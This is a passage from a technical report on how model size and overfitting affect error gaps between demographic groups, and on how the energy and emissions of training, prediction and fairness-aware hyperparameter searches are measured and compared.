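Increasing the number of parameters from 10 to 100 makes the gap about twelve times as wide. With 300 parameters, overfitting adds more error than noise does in the small group, but overfitting hardly matters in the large group.

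The table assumes that even the smallest model can represent the true pattern. Suppose instead that the 10-parameter model is too simple, with a bias of 0.05 in the large group and 0.30 in the small one, and that the 100-parameter model removes this bias. If the variance parts stay the same, the errors are:

| | 10 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Large group: noise + bias + variance | 1 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 1.051 | 1 + 0 + 0.010 = 1.010 |
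| Small group: noise + bias + variance | 1 + 0.30 + 0.020 = 1.320 | 1 + 0 + 0.251 = 1.251 |
| Loss gap | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The larger model now has the smaller gap, and both groups have lower errors. The result depends on the size of the small group. With 400 people in it, the simple model would have a gap of 0.27 and the larger model 0.32. With 5,000 people, the gaps would be 0.25 and 0.01. The two models would have equal gaps at about 456 people.

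In practice, developers usually train one model on everyone. If both groups followed the same pattern and their columns had the same distribution, one regression with 100 parameters on all 10,500 people would have a variance part of the error of 0.0096 in each group, with no gap between them. A small group is at a disadvantage only if its pattern or the distribution of its columns differs from the majority's. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group, errors rose in both groups because neither classifier could learn from the other group's data.

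Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derive a similar formula for a yes-or-no model that applies a threshold to a single column:

expected difference in error = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ measure how noisy each group's labels are, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group in the training data. The groups' errors are equal only if n₀ = (σ₀²/σ₁²) × n₁, so a group with twice the noise needs four times as many people.

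### How much of a real gap comes from too little data

Chen and colleagues estimated this for Adult, where they trained random forests on samples of different sizes and described each group's error with a curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, and δ is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data. The gap between women and men in false-negative rate fell by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. With unlimited data, the estimated gap would be about 0.04 in false-negative rate and 0.08 in false-positive rate.

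On the full training set, the forest's false-negative rate was 0.448 for women and 0.388 for men, a gap of 0.06. Its false-positive rate was 0.033 for women and 0.111 for men, a gap of 0.078, which was already at its estimated limit. Overfitting may account for about a third of the false-negative gap and almost none of the false-positive gap, but the uncertainty in the women's false-negative rate alone is about 0.06.

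Women are also the smaller group in Adult, and the forest made fewer errors on them than on men, probably because their data are less noisy. One method estimated the noise at 0.04 to 0.07 for women and 0.10 to 0.19 for men.

The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%.

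Some gaps come mainly from too little data. When a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, its squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could close this gap completely.

*Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose which data to add. The method estimates how each candidate example would change accuracy and group disparity on a small validation set, and selects for labelling only those predicted to improve both. The developer needs to know group membership only for people in the validation set.

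### Large networks and rare groups

The best evidence that larger models can treat groups less equally comes from image recognition. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes on two datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond from non-blond people. In Waterbirds, a set of images the researchers made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, it was to tell waterbirds from land birds.

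Both datasets contain a misleading shortcut, because most blond people in CelebA are women and most waterbirds appear against water. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs. The researchers gave each group the same total weight in training, which makes an error on a blond man count for far more than an error on a blond woman. This is called upweighting. They then measured the error of the worst-off group on test data:

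| | Small model | Models large enough to fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models made no errors on blond men in the training data, but they had memorized those photographs and did not recognize blond men in new ones. The average error over all groups fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

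The large models could also have learned to recognize hair and ignore gender. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors the solution that requires the least memorizing, and they illustrate this with 3,000 simulated examples. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for 10% of them, so a model that uses it has to memorize those 300. The genuine signal is noisier, and a rule based on it alone would be wrong about 16% of the time, leaving roughly 480 to memorize. The shortcut therefore requires less memorizing. If it were wrong for half of the examples, the model would have to memorize 1,500 of them, and the genuine signal would require less.

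The simulations fit this account. With 90% of the examples in the majority group, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for the largest models. When the groups were the same size, the large models beat all the small ones.

Upweighting loses its effect in large models for a related reason. Once a linear model can classify every training example correctly, training settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever weight each group has. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried discarding data until all four groups in CelebA were the same size, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small upweighted network trained on all the data.

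Small models helped only in combination with a correction for group size. Without upweighting, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every model size, and about 44% on Waterbirds.

### Gaps between groups of equal size

A model can also favor one group when all groups are the same size. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) examined whether a network trained on an easy and a hard group together therefore neglects the hard one.

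They first trained a network on each group alone and recorded the difference in accuracy. They then trained it on both groups and recorded the difference again. The amplification factor is

k = accuracy gap after joint training ÷ accuracy gap after separate training

Suppose the separate networks have accuracies of 90% and 80%. If k = 1.19, joint training widens the gap from 10 points to 11.9, and if k = 0.84, it narrows the gap to 8.4.

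ResNet-18, a fairly large image network, had a k of 1.19 ± 0.12, and LeNet, a much smaller one, had a k of 0.84 ± 0.04. The difference could mean that larger models are worse for the hard group, but the small networks had poor accuracy on the whole dataset, so their narrower gaps may only show that they learned neither group well.

Changing the size of one network is a cleaner test. As Bell and Sagun widened ResNet-18, the factor k fell to almost 1. This contradicts the simple overfitting argument but agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, in which larger models were better for equal groups. The factor also changed during training, peaking at about 1.2 early on and then falling to slightly above 1. A hyperparameter search that stops training early might therefore overstate the gap that a fully trained network would have.

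Bell and Sagun also tested ResNet-18 on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by perceived race. They made the groups the same size, gave them the same distribution of ages and trained the network to estimate age. It was less accurate on faces labeled Black than on most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than training on each group separately would predict. Adding photographs until this group was 1.6 times as large as the others narrowed the gaps. Showing the network the existing photographs twice as often helped less.

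### Tests on tabular data

Borza and colleagues tested the effect of model size in gradient-boosted trees, which developers often use for tabular data. They trained the models on Adult, a law-school dataset and a dataset about crime in American communities, with trees 1 to 8 levels deep and 1 to 500 trees per model. They compared groups on the true-positive rate, the true-negative rate and the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive person a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

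On Adult, the gaps between women and men in all three measures generally shrank as the models grew, with similar patterns for race and age. Overall performance usually improved too. With at least 200 trees of depth 5 or more, the AUC fell moderately, which suggests overfitting, but most of the narrowing had already happened in smaller models.

The researchers also varied each group's share of the training data in steps of 5%. On Adult, this hardly changed the gaps unless one group was almost or entirely absent. Bias explains the gaps better than variance does, because adding people from the worse-served group should have helped more if variance had been the main cause. A tree of depth 1 can test only one column, and if that column predicts men's incomes better than women's, the model will miss more high-earning women. Deeper trees can combine columns. The random forests of Tizpaz-Niari and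 colleagues fit this explanation, because those with a minimum leaf size were simpler and had wider gaps.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, compared logistic regression with neural networks of one to four layers on five tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. He was mainly interested in the person with the largest error, not the gap between groups. The training objective was

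L = (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss) over all people)

L is close to the average loss when λ is near zero, and close to the largest loss of any person when λ is very large. For three people with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, L is close to the average of 0.30 for a tiny λ, 0.34 for λ = 1 and 0.59 for λ = 10.

On COMPAS, extra layers hardly changed the average loss, but they allowed a much smaller maximum loss at the same average. Rigobon concludes that complexity can improve both measures. But he calculated the losses on the training data, which a more flexible model can nearly always fit better. The result shows that larger networks can reduce bias for the worst-off people, but not whether overfitting would cancel the benefit on new data, which is the point in dispute.

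*Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (2023) tested three types of neural network on three tabular benchmarks. It used neural architecture search (NAS), which automatically chooses settings such as the number and size of layers. Changing the settings alone greatly changed the demographic parity gap. A search that scored models on both accuracy and this gap found models with much smaller gaps and little or no loss of accuracy. Because model size varied along with other settings, the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

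Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have compared model types and training methods more than model sizes. The 2026 comparison of tabular foundation models described earlier is a weak test of the effect of size, because those models also differ in design and training data.

### Why the studies disagree

Sagawa and colleagues' worst result required a very small group, a misleading shortcut and a model large enough to memorize every training example. Borza and colleagues' experiment on Adult met few of these conditions. To compare women and men, they trained on roughly 14,000 people, the number of women in the training portion, and in most runs both groups were large. In the regression example, extra parameters start to narrow the gap once the small group reaches a size far below 5,000.

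The effect of model size also depends on whether training corrects for group size. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size made the worst-off group's error much worse only when they upweighted smaller groups. Borza and colleagues balanced positive and negative outcomes in training but did not upweight groups. A developer who adds upweighting to a hyperparameter search therefore has reason to include small and strongly regularized models, since large ones may cancel its effect. Without upweighting, there is less reason to avoid large models, but the gaps between groups may be wide at every size.

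Regularization can make a large model behave more like a small one. In Sagawa and colleagues' upweighted networks, a strong penalty on large weights lowered the worst-group error but raised the average error. Large models with this penalty did better than small ones on Waterbirds but worse on CelebA. In Bell and Sagun's experiments with equal groups, the same kind of penalty had almost no effect on amplification. Penalizing how sharply the network's output responds to changes in its input did reduce amplification, bringing k below 1. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a small group.

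To find out why a particular model has a larger error for one group, Chen and colleagues suggest retraining it on many random resamples of the training data and counting how often the predictions for each group change. If they change much more often in the group with the larger error, variance is a likely cause, and more data or stronger regularization may help. If they change equally often in both groups, the cause is more likely to be bias, which a larger model may reduce, or noise, which additional columns may reduce.

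### Overfitting and the demographic parity gap

Overfitting directly affects errors, and therefore the loss gap and the equalized odds gap. It affects the demographic parity gap indirectly, because that gap depends only on the share of each group that receives a positive prediction.

An invented model for Adult shows how differently the measures can respond. At first, it has a true-positive rate of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.07 for both women and men. Then it overfits on women only, so that it finds fewer of the women with high incomes and wrongly flags more of the others:

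| | Before | After overfitting on women |
|---|---|---|
| Women's true-positive rate | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Women's false-positive rate | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Women's error rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Men's error rate | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Equalized odds gap (larger difference) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Loss gap | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The model now makes almost twice as many errors on women, yet two of the three gaps have halved. The demographic parity gap narrowed because the false alarms brought women's rate of positive predictions closer to men's. The loss gap narrowed because the model was initially more accurate for women. Only the equalized odds gap reflects the added errors. A search that minimizes the demographic parity gap could favor this kind of overfitting.

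Pang and colleagues state informally that, under suitable conditions, the difference between one group's loss and the overall loss sets a lower limit for the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps. The conditions matter because a constant predictor can have a wide loss gap while the other two gaps are zero.

A demographic parity gap can also be small on the training data but wider on new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* when they compared women and men in the COMPAS data. They tested ordinary training and three methods that penalize disparity during training. All four produced a wider gap on test data than on training data, especially when there was little training data. Some of the penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it. A developer who checks a penalized model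 only on its training data may therefore overestimate how well the penalty worked.

They also derived an upper limit on how much wider the gap should be on new data, on average. With n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups and n in total, one version of the limit is

√[(n/2) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I]

where I measures how much the trained model's parameters reveal about the people in the training data. For 1,000 people and the same I, the limit is 2.7 times as high for groups of 900 and 100 as for two groups of 500. The true outcomes do not appear in the formula, because the demographic parity gap doesn't use them.

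Laakom and colleagues found that a small demographic parity gap can fail to carry over to new people, particularly when data is scarce. They varied the amount of data and the training method but not the size of the model. It is still an open question whether this failure is more common in larger models.

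## How much energy do the models use, and how well is it measured?

Training one model on tabular data about people uses little energy, from less than one joule to a few thousand joules. The most common measuring software takes a reading every 15 seconds by default, which is longer than many of these models take to train. The software can still detect large differences between model families, but small differences between two trials may be measurement error.

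### From power readings to grams

CodeCarbon, which Pagliari and colleagues used in their 2024 search, runs alongside the training code and tracks three parts of the computer. CodeCarbon's documentation lists a preferred source and a fallback for each:

| Component | Preferred source | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Energy counter built into the chip | Rated power × how busy the chip is, or a fixed number of watts |
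| Graphics card (GPU) | Reading from the manufacturer's software | None, so the total leaves the card out |
| Memory | Direct reading, available on few machines | Estimate from the likely number of memory modules |

When the software has power readings, it calculates energy by multiplying each reading by the time since the last one and adding the results. Readings of 60, 80 and 70 watts at 15-second intervals give (60 + 80 + 70) × 15 = 3,150 joules. CodeCarbon's *Power Estimation* explains that when the chip has an energy counter, the program divides the change in the counter by the elapsed time to get the average power, so the average includes any brief spike between two readings.

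On many computers, energy-tracking programs have to estimate the processor's energy use because they can't measure it. Since 2020, Linux has generally let only administrators read RAPL, Intel's energy counter, because of a security flaw. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, the January 2026 paper on the ECOpt search tool, CodeCarbon had to estimate the processor's energy on three of the five machines. Estimates also vary by program. When they don't recognize a processor, CodeCarbon assumes it uses 85 watts and Eco2AI, a similar program, assumes 100 watts, according to *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025). Using Eco2AI instead of CodeCarbon could therefore raise the processor estimate by 18%.

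The last step multiplies energy by the carbon intensity of the local grid. If CodeCarbon has no data for a country, it uses a world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Converting energy use to carbon emissions can reverse a ranking of models. *Who Wins the Race?* (Chattaraj, Chimalakonda and colleagues, 2025) reports 142 joules for training a random forest on the Adult dataset and 563 joules for a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin between two classes. If one team trained the forest in Germany, at 380 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and another trained the support vector machine on a grid at 40 grams, the forest would cause more emissions despite using about a quarter of the energy. The 40-gram figure is roughly what Bothe, Saffar and Varshney's results in *Energy and Latency First* (2026) imply for their location.

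| | Energy | In kilowatt-hours | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 142 J | 0.0000395 | 380 g | 15.0 mg |
| Support vector machine | 563 J | 0.000156 | 40 g | 6.3 mg |

The support vector machine used four times as much energy as the forest but caused less than half the emissions. If the two teams had swapped locations, the forest would have emitted 1.6 milligrams and the support vector machine 59.

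### Tests against a meter

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared CodeCarbon's energy estimates with readings from a cheap meter between the computer and the wall socket. A camera filmed the meter's display, and software read the digits at the start and end of each run. The computer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and Fischer averaged three runs.

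CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20% to 30% too low, which is unsurprising because it leaves out cooling and power supply losses. Fischer also tested a cruder method that multiplies running time by a fixed power, here 300 watts. Its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, whose real power draw reached as much as 534 watts.

CodeCarbon's error varies, so it can rank models wrongly even when they run on the same computer. Suppose model A uses 100 joules and model B uses 110. If CodeCarbon reads 20% low for A and 30% low for B, it reports 80 and 77 joules, and B wrongly appears more efficient. Variation of this size can reverse the order of two models whose true energy use differs by less than about 14%, but not the five- or tenfold differences that are common between model families.

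Fischer also ran the image classifiers on the processor alone, which is how developers usually train tabular models. CodeCarbon's error in joules was then more than ten times as large for nearly every model. Fischer gives these errors in joules, not percentages, so part of the increase may be due to the processor using more energy for the same work. Fischer tested neither tabular models nor training, so CodeCarbon's error in a tabular search is unknown.

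Software can also overestimate power use. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* describes a desktop computer that drew 125 watts at the plug while CodeCarbon reported 137. Two counters on the chip each showed 68 watts, so CodeCarbon had probably counted the same energy twice. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) found that one benchmark's power readings for graphics cards came from Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, which changed how often readings were taken and gave falsely low values. These correlated poorly with readings from an external meter.

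Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal such errors. In the ECOpt experiments, repeated readings varied by no more than 1.5%, but the paper acknowledges that CodeCarbon can be wrong by up to 40%. The paper also cites a global average for data centers of 1.56 watts of electricity for every watt of computing, with most of the difference going to cooling. CodeCarbon's figures for the computer don't include this extra electricity.

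### Runs that last less than a second

Chattaraj and colleagues' logistic regression trained on Adult in 0.039 seconds. The lowest emissions in the 2024 search, 0.070 milligrams for a decision tree on COMPAS, correspond to about 0.7 joules at the average carbon intensity of US electricity. A processor drawing 80 watts uses that much in nine milliseconds, so a background program running during training could change the result considerably.

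Bothe and colleagues measured the energy used for predictions by sampling power every 50 milliseconds. One model's run was so short that the software recorded an average power of 0.5 watts, less than a tenth of the figure for any other model. They marked the result as an error and left it out of their comparisons.

As precautions, Chattaraj and colleagues stopped all unnecessary programs, warmed up the processor for five seconds, ran each task ten times in random order with 30-second pauses, and subtracted the energy that the idle operating system used. A developer can also train the same model many times within one measurement and divide the total energy by the number of repeats. A thousand repeats of the logistic regression would take 39 seconds, long enough for several readings at the default interval.

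By default, CodeCarbon reads the energy counter for the whole processor, so if eight trials run on one chip at once, it can't measure each trial's energy separately. Researchers who need a figure for each trial have to run the trials one at a time. Alternatively, they can retrain only the models on the Pareto front and measure energy then.

### Energy by model family

Chattaraj and colleagues trained the same types of model in Python and R. These are their figures for training on the Adult dataset, with processor and memory energy added. The neural network predicted a number, while the other models answered a yes-or-no question.

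| Model | Python | R |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 J | 248 J |
| Random forest | 142 J | 861 J |
| Support vector machine | 563 J | 2,526 J |
| Neural network | 3,615 J | 63 J |

In Python, the neural network used about 700 times as much energy as the logistic regression and 25 times as much as the forest. In R, it used the least of the four. The two languages' standard packages may have trained networks of different sizes, in which case the comparison isn't like for like. For logistic regression, changing the language made a bigger difference than replacing it with a forest in Python would have done. A ranking of families by energy therefore applies only to particular software with particular settings. (The table omits decision trees because their Python figures are almost identical to those for the support vector machine, which suggests a mistake.)

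The study didn't include gradient-boosted trees, but Bothe and colleagues tested LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost. Their models predicted from recent signal strengths whether a phone in a moving vehicle was about to switch to another cell tower. Training LightGBM took 4.2 seconds and 468 joules, while training each of five neural networks took 12,600 to 21,200 joules. LightGBM also had the highest F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the true-positive rate, at 0.974, compared with 0.914 for the best neural network.

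LightGBM was more accurate and used less energy than every neural network, so this task had no trade-off between accuracy and energy. The task favored tree models because the data were simulated and a simple rule determined the outcome. Giving LightGBM hand-made features that nearly encoded that rule raised its F1 by only 0.003, so its advantage came mostly from the type of model.

### Which hyperparameters drive energy

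Energy use depends mostly on how much work training requires. In *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one hyperparameter at a time in five image models and trained each version five times. The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, had by far the clearest effect. With more epochs, the processor and memory used more energy in all five models, and the graphics card used more in four.

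They varied the number of epochs only between 75% and 125% of the original setting. Accuracy rose with the number of epochs in just one model. Of the 11 changes that significantly lowered the processor's energy use, eight left accuracy about the same, one improved it and two reduced it. Stopping training somewhat earlier therefore often saved energy without reducing accuracy, though larger cuts might reduce it.

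The learning rate had a weaker effect, even when it varied from a tenth to ten times its original value. Higher rates were associated with lower graphics-card energy use in three models, but also with lower accuracy in two. Wang and colleagues measured the card's power with nvidia-smi, which gave falsely low values in the benchmark, so the small differences they found in graphics-card energy are doubtful. The effect of epochs is more convincing because it also appears in the running time and the processor's counter.

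For forests and boosted trees, the number of trees plays a similar role to the number of epochs, because each extra tree adds work on the training rows. *The More the Merrier?* (2024) tested ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, on tabular data. Ensembles of two models used 37% less energy than ensembles of three, which used 27% less than ensembles of four. The larger ensembles weren't significantly more accurate. Training each member on only part of the data also saved energy without a significant loss of accuracy. In *Data-Centric Green AI* (2022), using fewer rows cut energy by up to 62% for the least affected algorithm and up to 92% for random forests.

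Developers often use a model's parameter count as a stand-in for its energy use because it requires no measurement. The ECOpt paper tested this on image networks making predictions. In a plain network, adding layers increased parameters, arithmetic operations, running time and energy together. With other settings, the parameter count did not track energy use. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, moving the filters in longer steps reduced the computation but not the number of parameters.

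They then compared the measures across the architectures that ECOpt tried in a search of 200 trials. These are the correlations with the energy used for predictions:

| Measure | Correlation with prediction energy |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.12 |
| Number of arithmetic operations | 0.26 |
| Running time | 0.79 |

Parameter counts were therefore useless for ranking these networks by energy use. The paper suggests that counting operations did little better because small networks left much of the graphics card idle. Size was also a poor guide to energy use among Bothe and colleagues' models. Their LightGBM model had 16,317 leaves (the end points of its trees) and one of their neural networks had 16,753 parameters, but the network used four times as much energy per prediction.

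Running time is a good substitute for measured energy only when the models run on the same hardware and keep it about equally busy. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), average power ranged from 44 watts for a simple linear model to 1,083 watts for a large language model on two graphics cards. The language model therefore used about 25 times as much energy per second as the linear model.

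### Training energy and prediction energy

Once a model is in use, every prediction adds to the energy of its training:

lifetime energy = training energy + number of predictions × energy per prediction

Dividing the training energy by the energy per prediction gives the number of predictions at which use has consumed as much as training. Chattaraj and colleagues measured both in Python. The last column below assumes that they made predictions for the 20% of Adult set aside for testing, or 9,768 people:

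| Model | Training | Predictions for 9,768 people | Predictions that equal one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.1 J | 0.8 J | 63,000 |
| Random forest | 142 J | 3.9 J | 359,000 |
| Support vector machine | 563 J | 199 J | 28,000 |
| Support vector machine, predicting a number | 962 J | 254 J | 37,000 |
| Neural network, predicting a number | 3,615 J | 3.8 J | 9.2 million |

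A lender that scores 10,000 applicants a year with the forest would use about 4 joules on predictions and 142 on each retraining. Training energy is the right thing to compare here, although the amounts are tiny. A payment company that scores 10 million transactions a day would use about 4,000 joules a day on predictions, 28 times the energy of one training run, so comparing training energy would be almost no help in identifying the model that uses the least.

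A search that minimizes training energy could choose a model that uses more energy overall. Of the two models that predict a number, the support vector machine took about a quarter as much energy to train as the neural network, but it used 26 millijoules per prediction, compared with 0.4 for the network. After about 104,000 predictions, the support vector machine would have used more energy in total.

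In Bothe and colleagues' figures, LightGBM used 468 joules in training and 4.9 millijoules per prediction, so about 95,000 predictions would use as much energy as training. One phone making 25 predictions a second would take about an hour to reach that total. Their statement that predictions overtake training "within seconds of deployment" therefore seems to hold only for a fleet of about a thousand phones. Over a year of continuous use, a single phone would use more than 8,000 times the training energy.

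Energy per prediction also depends on how the model runs. The figures for Adult come from scoring thousands of people in one batch, and a service that scores people one by one would probably use more energy per person. Bothe and colleagues found that LightGBM used a tenth as much energy as the best neural network when predictions ran in an unbroken loop, but about a third as much when they added pauses, as in real use, because the processor also draws power while it waits. Batch size had an even larger effect in the ECOpt experiments with the language model Gemma 3. Processing 831 texts at once produced 38 times as many words or word fragments per joule as processing them one at a time.

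The ECOpt paper reports that Meta reserves 70% of its machine-learning data centers for predictions, and that Amazon says predictions account for up to 90% of computing costs. Both companies serve enormous numbers of users. A university that predicts bar exam results for a few thousand graduates a year makes far fewer predictions, so it should look at the energy used in training.

### Pretrained models move the cost to prediction

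Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN change this calculation because they are already trained. A user gives the model a table with known outcomes and the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report for the latest version of TabPFN covered here, states that such models have overtaken gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium tables.

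In basic use, the model processes the known rows again whenever someone asks for predictions. The report on an earlier version, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), gives the time for r rows and c columns as roughly proportional to

r² × c + r × c²

with c capped at 500. For a table like Adult, with many more rows than columns, the first term dominates, so doubling the number of rows takes about four times as long.

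Gangwani and Bansal (2025), in *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models*, timed predictions for 16,300 people in Adult:

| Model | Accuracy | Time for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | 87.5% | 0.010 seconds |
| TabPFN 1.0 | 86.0% | 24.3 seconds |
| TabICL | 85.7% | 148 seconds |

The study that ran TabPFN didn't measure the run's energy use in joules. The graphics card it used has a maximum power of 70 watts, so the run would have used at most about 1,700 joules on the card. The random forest in Chattaraj and colleagues' study would need about 6 joules to score the same number of people.

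The tree models, however, needed tuning. Gangwani and Bansal tried 15 settings for each one with three-fold cross-validation, or 45 training runs before the final one. If every run used as much energy as Chattaraj and colleagues' forest, tuning and training one model would take about 6,500 joules. TabPFN would then use less energy than the tree model for a single batch of 16,300 predictions, and more from the fourth batch on. This is a rough comparison across different machines, and it leaves out the energy of pretraining, which is shared across all of TabPFN's users.

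TabPFN 1.0 is also an old version, and newer models seem to be much faster. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (November 2026) compared prediction quality with the total compute used for fitting and predicting. XGBoost was best when compute was most limited, but on one collection of datasets TabICL was slightly better at 0.4 seconds and above. The study measured compute in seconds and arithmetic operations, which don't translate directly into energy.

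Measured energy figures for TabPFN are rare. *TS2TabPFN* (2026) reports them for a method that turns time series into tables and passes them to TabPFN. The whole process used between 0.16 watt-hours (576 joules) on the smallest of five datasets and 456 watt-hours (1.6 million joules) on the largest. On a household power dataset, it finished about seven times as fast as DrCIF, an established time-series method, but saved only two thirds of the energy, because it drew 96 watts on average and DrCIF drew 40. The study does not compare the method with boosted trees.

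Developers can avoid most of the energy used for prediction through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. *TabPFN-2.5* describes a tool that converts the pretrained model's predictions for one dataset into a small neural network or a set of trees. On tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, these smaller models had competitive accuracy and needed less computation to run. Distillation adds a training step, so it saves energy only if the small model makes enough predictions to offset the energy used in training.

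## What does it cost in energy to find or build a model with a smaller gap?

On small tabular datasets about people, searching for a model with a smaller gap between groups usually emits some grams of CO2-equivalent. Training one model with a bias-mitigation method emits half a gram or less. Both amounts grow quickly with more data and larger models.

### The bill for a whole search

A search emits roughly as much as one trial multiplied by the number of trials. In the 2024 search by Pagliari and colleagues, the most accurate model on Adult emitted 3.92 milligrams, so 2,000 trials like it would emit about 8 grams. At the American average of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, that is the electricity a 2-kilowatt heater uses in 41 seconds. Other models give very different bills:

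| What one trial trains | One trial | 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on Adult (Pagliari and colleagues) | 3.92 mg | 8 g |
| Average of four families on Adult (De Martino and colleagues) | 26 mg | 52 g |
| Neural network on Loan Default (Pagliari and colleagues) | 256 mg | 512 g |
| Small language model, adapted to one task | 1.1 kg | 2.2 tonnes |

The last row is based on the 3.1 kilowatt-hours that *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) cites for fine-tuning a small version of the language model BERT. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new task. Few developers would run 2,000 fine-tuning trials, but even 50 would emit 54 kilograms.

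The mix of model families affects a search's emissions more than the exact number of trials does. On the bar exam data, the most accurate neural network in the 2024 search emitted 97 milligrams and the best XGBoost model emitted 0.76. If these figures were typical of their model families and a fifth of the trials were neural networks, the neural networks would cause 97% of the search's emissions. Giving them fewer trials would then save more than refining the search method.

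*Fair and green hyperparameter optimization* (Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti, 2024) cites a rule that the computation a search needs is proportional to the product of the computation per example, the number of training examples and the number of trials. A table of 3 million rows, about 60 times as many as Adult has, would therefore raise the 52 grams to about 3 kilograms. Ten-fold cross-validation would multiply that by roughly ten, because each trial would train ten models.

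Measurements of whole searches are rare. *ExaTune* has some for random forests on Adult. The first three searches below each tried 0.14% of a grid of settings, and the last tried all of it:

| Search method | Time | Energy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optuna | 38 minutes | 21,600 J | 0.8585 |
| Hyperband | 79 minutes | 29,300 J | 0.8585 |
| Bayesian optimization | 70 minutes | 37,700 J | 0.8587 |
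| Every combination | 8 hours 27 minutes | not recorded | 0.8592 |

Trying about 700 times as many settings raised the score by less than 0.001. Hyperband, which stops weak candidates early, took twice as long as Optuna and used more energy. The energy figures imply an average power of 6 to 10 watts, which is low for a processor training forests for an hour, so they probably leave out part of the computer's consumption.

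Developing a new search method uses more energy than these single searches suggest. In *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning*, Tornede, Tornede and colleagues (2021) note that researchers who propose a method usually test it on many datasets and rerun its competitors on all of them. Most of the emissions come from evaluating candidate models. They also cite evidence that the choice of model, data center and hardware can change a project's footprint by a factor of 1,000, and the data center's location alone by a factor of up to ten.

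A search could in principle save more energy than it uses by finding a model that needs less energy per prediction. *How Green is AutoML for Tabular Data?* (Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan, 2025) therefore counts the energy used for later predictions as well as for developing and running the search software. For small tables, recovering the energy used by the search takes a very long time. The 2,000 trials that emit 52 grams use about 553,000 joules. In Chattaraj and colleagues' figures, a logistic regression uses 0.3 millijoules less per prediction than a random forest, so replacing the forest would recover the search energy after about 1.7 billion predictions.

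*Towards Multi-objective Green AutoML* (Lindauer, 2024) describes a search for accurate, low-emission image networks that replace multiplication with operations on bits that take less computation. One setting improved accuracy by 2.63 percentage points and cut emissions by 32%.

A developer can also avoid part of the search by using other people's results. *MetaQuRe* provides records of models' predictive quality and resource use across hundreds of datasets, along with a method that picks an algorithm according to the user's priorities. By comparison, the filter that Pagliari and colleagues built learned from only five datasets. The *MetaQuRe* records don't include the gap between groups, so a developer would still have to measure it.

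### Trying settings on half the data

Candelieri and colleagues' method, FanG-HPO, searches for models with a low error rate and a small demographic parity gap. If a dataset has several protected attributes, it uses the largest of their gaps. The Pareto front includes these two measures but not energy. FanG-HPO saves computing time by evaluating some settings on only half of the data, which uses half as much of the search's fixed budget as a full evaluation.

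Results from half the data can be misleading, especially about a gap that depends on a small group. The program therefore fits four Gaussian processes, one for each measure at each data size. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. The standard deviation is small near settings the search has tried and large far from them.

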